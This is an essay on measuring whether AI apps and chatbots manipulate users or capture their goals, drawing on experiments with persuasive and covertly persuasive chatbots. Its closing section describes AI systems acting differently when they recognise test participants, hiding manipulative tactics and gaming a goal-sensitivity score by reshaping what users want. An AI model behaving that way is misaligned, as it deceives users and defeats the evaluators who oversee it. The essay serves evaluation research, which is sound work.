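*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a shopping experiment that gave people new information after they had made a choice. The 2,012 participants, all frequent ebook readers, picked a book from a real catalogue using a search page or a chatbot. They could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books the system had promoted and offered the choice again. Among people whose chatbot had actively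 pushed certain books, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

Some people who changed their minds may have decided the book wasn't very good, and others may have resented being steered. To separate these reasons, the researchers could give one group only the correct facts and tell another group about the system's motive as well.

### Taking the AI away

The researchers would also randomly assign some users to give up the app for a few weeks. Zhao and colleagues showed that this is possible, screening 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants. They asked the comparison group to abstain for one day, partly so that similar numbers would drop out of both groups. Even so, 26% of that group left before the end, compared with 14% of the people who abstained for two weeks. If the people most attached to an app are more likely to leave one group than the other, the comparison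 will be misleading.

Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had abstained for longer reported feeling more autonomous and competent than the others. The difference had not been significant when the abstinence ended. This is encouraging, but people can feel more in control without their choices following their goals more closely.

Removing an AI also removes its help. A shy man might use an AI app to work out what to say when he invites someone for a drink. Without it, he might stay at home more often even though he wanted to go out just as much. In that case, the app had been making his choices more sensitive to his goals.

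### Changing the system's objective

To detect outside control, researchers have to vary the system's objective. Salvi and colleagues did this by randomly selecting a fifth of the books in their study for promotion. People who used a search page that listed promoted books near the top chose one 22.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. People who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them chose one 61.2% of the time. Because the promoted books were selected at random, these readers' choices were partly following the chatbot's objective.

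Few readers noticed which books the system had favoured. When Salvi and colleagues asked them, those with the persuasive chatbot averaged only 17.9% on a measure of accuracy. Satisfaction ratings can't replace a test of goal sensitivity either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalised AI advice could change people's behaviour without a detectable change in how they evaluated the AI, although some reported feeling more influenced by it.

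But the book experiment didn't vary what readers wanted. Someone who would enjoy any of fifty thrillers loses little if a chatbot steers her to one of them. The researchers studying the companion app would therefore vary both the users' goals and the app's objective. One version of the app would earn money from long conversations, and another from restaurant bookings. They could then see whether the way people spent their Friday evenings changed with the bonus or with the app's source of income.

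| What the researchers find | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Choices don't follow the new goal until the researchers correct a false belief | A mistake |
| Choices follow neither the goal nor the system's objective, although the person knows the facts and wants the result | A habit |
| The person does whatever the AI suggests, but its suggestions change with her goal and not with the system's objective | Deference |
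| Choices change with the system's objective and hardly at all with the person's goal | Outside control |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If the app lies to a user about her friends to keep her talking, she is making a mistake that also puts her under its control. A habit can also end when the app is removed, because the notifications that triggered it stop. So better choices after the app's removal don't show outside control unless the user's choices also followed the app's objective.

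### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 400 people take part. Half use the version of the app that profits from long conversations, and the other half go without it. In each half, 100 people have goal A, to stay in and finish the book, and 100 have goal B, to go out with friends.

| | Stayed in, of those with goal A | Stayed in, of those with goal B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
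| With the app | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| Without the app | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The gap is a simple measure of goal sensitivity. It would be 100 points if everyone did what their goal required and 0 if goals made no difference. Even without the app, 30% of people acted against their goal, perhaps because they were tired or a friend cancelled. So a small gap means little until the researchers compare it with another group's.

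The standard error of the gap with the app is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The true gap could therefore easily be anywhere from about −10 to 18 points, so these users may still have been responding to their goals a little. The difference between the two gaps is much clearer. It is 36 points with a standard error of about 9.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

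These results show that the app weakened the link between people's goals and their choices, but not that the app's objective replaced those goals. Suppose another 200 people use the version that profits from restaurant bookings, and 41% of those with goal A and 37% of those with goal B stay in. The gap between the two groups is still only 4 points, but changing the app's objective lowers the share of people who stay in from 60% to 39%, a difference of 21 points with a standard error of about 5. Whether these users stay in on Friday evening depends more on how the app makes money than on their own goals.

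### When the goals move

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 people use a different app for six months and nobody pays them a bonus. At the start, half want quiet evenings at home and half want to go out. At the end, 85% want to stay at home and 15% want to go out. At both points, 90% of them do what they want.

The gap is 90 − 10 = 80 points at both the start and the end, so by this measure the users have kept excellent control over their choices. But the share who stay at home has risen from 50% to 78% because their goals have changed. This may be the second kind of preference capture, which the gap does not detect.

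A randomly chosen group without the app would help show how much of the change the app caused. If that group moved from 50:50 to 55:45, the app would account for about 30 of the 35 points. The researchers could also vary the app's objective again. If users of the restaurant version came to prefer going out, people's goals would be shifting toward whatever earns the app money. A shift in only one direction is weaker evidence, because the users may have discovered that they enjoy quiet evenings.

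### Which goals to compare with

Whether the change is bad for users depends on the baseline it is compared with. What they wanted before is the easiest baseline to measure, but it may be the wrong one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Her earlier goal may deserve priority if she is giving in to temptation, but if she has recovered, an assistant that kept refusing would be holding her to a goal she no longer has reason to pursue.

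The second baseline is what people would have wanted without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's goals develop with the system and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. This baseline allows for people changing as they get older or have children. But it counts honest teaching as influence just as it does deception, and Harms's manipulation formula has the same fault. If a chatbot accurately answers a man's questions about farming and he comes to care about animals, his goals have moved away from the baseline.

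A life without AI also contains other influences. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants asked family, friends or colleagues for the help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and those people have aims of their own. The comparison will become harder as people who have never used AI become rarer. Someone who gives up AI for a month may keep goals that it has already shaped, and her friends will still be using it.

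Akbulut and colleagues compared AI with another source of one-sided information, a set of cards, rather than with no information. In the finance experiments, the AI was more likely than the cards to change people's minds about how to invest. In the health experiments, a model given a covert goal but told not to deceive anyone was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. A system that seems influential compared with no information could therefore seem harmless compared with one-sided cards.

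*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping a system's influence instead of banning it. The cap would limit how far the system may move people's preferences from a baseline, both in total and at each step. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and a person's stage of development. A cap would stop an app from turning someone into a recluse in a week, but it would also restrict an unusually good teacher and permit small harmful changes.

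The third baseline, used in the definition of preference capture, is what people would endorse after informed reflection. Nobody can observe it directly. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a version in which the person has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. He asks whether such reflection would have a definite result, whether the person would stay sane, and how many people would end up with true beliefs.

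In a more modest test, researchers could wait six months, then show a user her original answers, explain how the app makes money, give her two weeks without it and ask which goals she wants to keep. But Byrnes points out that a brainwashed person would be happy about having been brainwashed, so he thinks the judgement should come beforehand.

A test could ask people at the start which changes they would welcome. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that influence people consent to is guidance, therapy or coaching. Another replies that quite a few people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel their coach or therapist manipulated them.

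No baseline is good enough alone, but each has different faults. If a user's new goal conflicts with what she wanted before, with what similar people want without the app, and with what she says she wants after a break and a full explanation, researchers can reasonably conclude that the AI has captured her. If the baselines disagree, researchers should report the disagreement instead of combining them into one score.

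### Counsel and manipulation

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments. Byrnes argues that there is no principled distinction between good advice and manipulation.

Byrnes starts from how people ordinarily think about free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action back to Bob's will instead of hers. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own. But every desire has causes, even the ones people are proudest of. A wish that came from an honest book has outside causes, just like one that came from an advertisement. Byrnes thinks people then tend to say "counsel" when they like the influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

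Byrnes considers possible replacements for this intuition and finds none that works for the AI systems he studies. One is to require that an AI not care what people end up wanting. He objects that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and that what people believe affects what they want.

This is also a problem for the experiment with the app. If a school changes a tutor's objective from teaching French to teaching Spanish, the pupils will start choosing Spanish films. Their choices follow the tutor's objective, but nobody would say that the tutor has captured them.

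In reply to Byrnes, Harms separates a person's plans from what he values for its own sake. An AI may tell him that a shop is closed, and he will change his plan to go there. On Harms's provisional rule, it shouldn't tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes accepts that he might have overstated his objection, but says he has no good idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he works on. Another problem with the rule is that the stories about pigs may be true.

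An experiment can avoid part of the problem by varying whether the system's advice is good. An honest adviser should find it easier to persuade people of true claims than false ones, and easier to sell them books they will like than books they won't. If a system persuades people of true and false claims equally well, its influence doesn't depend on the merits of what it says. This test can't settle how much anyone ought to care about pigs, because there is no agreed right answer to test against. Byrnes may well be right that no general line exists, but researchers can still object to an app whose users lose interest in their friends only when the app profits from it.

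### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

An app can also change what people want without persuading them of anything. If a woman turns down enough invitations, her friends may stop asking, and after a while she may stop wanting to go. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses such preferences using the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A process the fox doesn't control has fitted his desires to what he can get, whereas a Buddhist might train himself to want less.

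Elster uses such cases against the view that we should simply satisfy people's desires. If desires adapted without limit, whatever we did would satisfy them. An app whose users always came to want what it offered would pass any test that compared their choices with their current goals.

But adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences formed this way are fully rational and worth pursuing. A man who moves to a village without a cinema and takes up walking hasn't lost control of his life. The researchers could restore the lost option and see whether the preference changes. If the woman's friends start inviting her again and she soon wants to go, her liking for quiet evenings depended on having no invitations. If she still prefers the app, she may have adapted more deeply, or she may just like it better.

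### False alarms

Laboratory tests already produce too many false alarms to screen well for cocaine dependence, and false alarms would be a bigger problem here if capture is rare. Sharma and colleagues seldom found severe potential for distortion, although they counted conversations rather than people. Suppose an app has captured one in a thousand of its users, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

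Among 100,000 users, the app has captured 100, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are real cases. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 24% of the people flagged by both would be real cases. The errors probably would be related, because a person who misunderstood the bonus once may misunderstand it again.

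Comparing groups avoids this problem but can hide a small number of serious cases. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in only 2% of users. If the companion app reduced the gap from 40 points to 0 for 2% of its users and did not affect anyone else, the average gap would be 39.2. A study with a standard error of several points could not detect that 0.8-point drop. Researchers would have to decide in advance which users were most likely to be at risk, such as people who say they are lonely, and test enough of them separately.

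### Privacy

Researchers have to follow the same people for months to detect a lasting change. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations. Zhao and colleagues had to monitor people's ChatGPT accounts. Researchers studying the companion app would also need to know what people want and where they spend their Friday evenings.

A record of what each user wants and which messages change her mind would be very useful to a company that wanted to manipulate her. Independent researchers could keep these records and give the developer only group results. They would still need the developer's help to change the app's objective, so the developer would learn how the test works.

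### Training a system to pass

A developer that knows the test can train its system to do well on it. The system might learn to recognise participants, for example when they mention a bonus for staying in, and leave them alone but not other users.

Training might also remove most of a chatbot's manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, without making it much less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues counted these tactics in conversations about public policy. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when they told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a covert goal. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs.

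In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, when the chatbot was told to hide its attempts at persuasion, 40.7% of readers still chose a promoted book, about twice the rate expected by chance. Readers' accuracy in identifying the promoted books fell to 9.5%. Hiding made the chatbot less persuasive, but these models were only following an instruction. A system trained for months to persuade people without detection might lose less persuasiveness.

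The gap is especially risky as a training target. If a developer rewarded the companion app whenever users' choices matched their goals, the app could earn that reward by helping people go out when they wanted to, or by making them want to stay at home. In the invented example, the app that changed its users' goals scored 80 points, twice the score with no app.

Measuring goals before and after would detect that strategy, at least until the system learned to influence people's answers. Keeping the test out of training would help more. But a company that tests twenty versions of an app and releases the one with the best score may still pick a version that is good at passing the test, even though it never trained any of them to pass.
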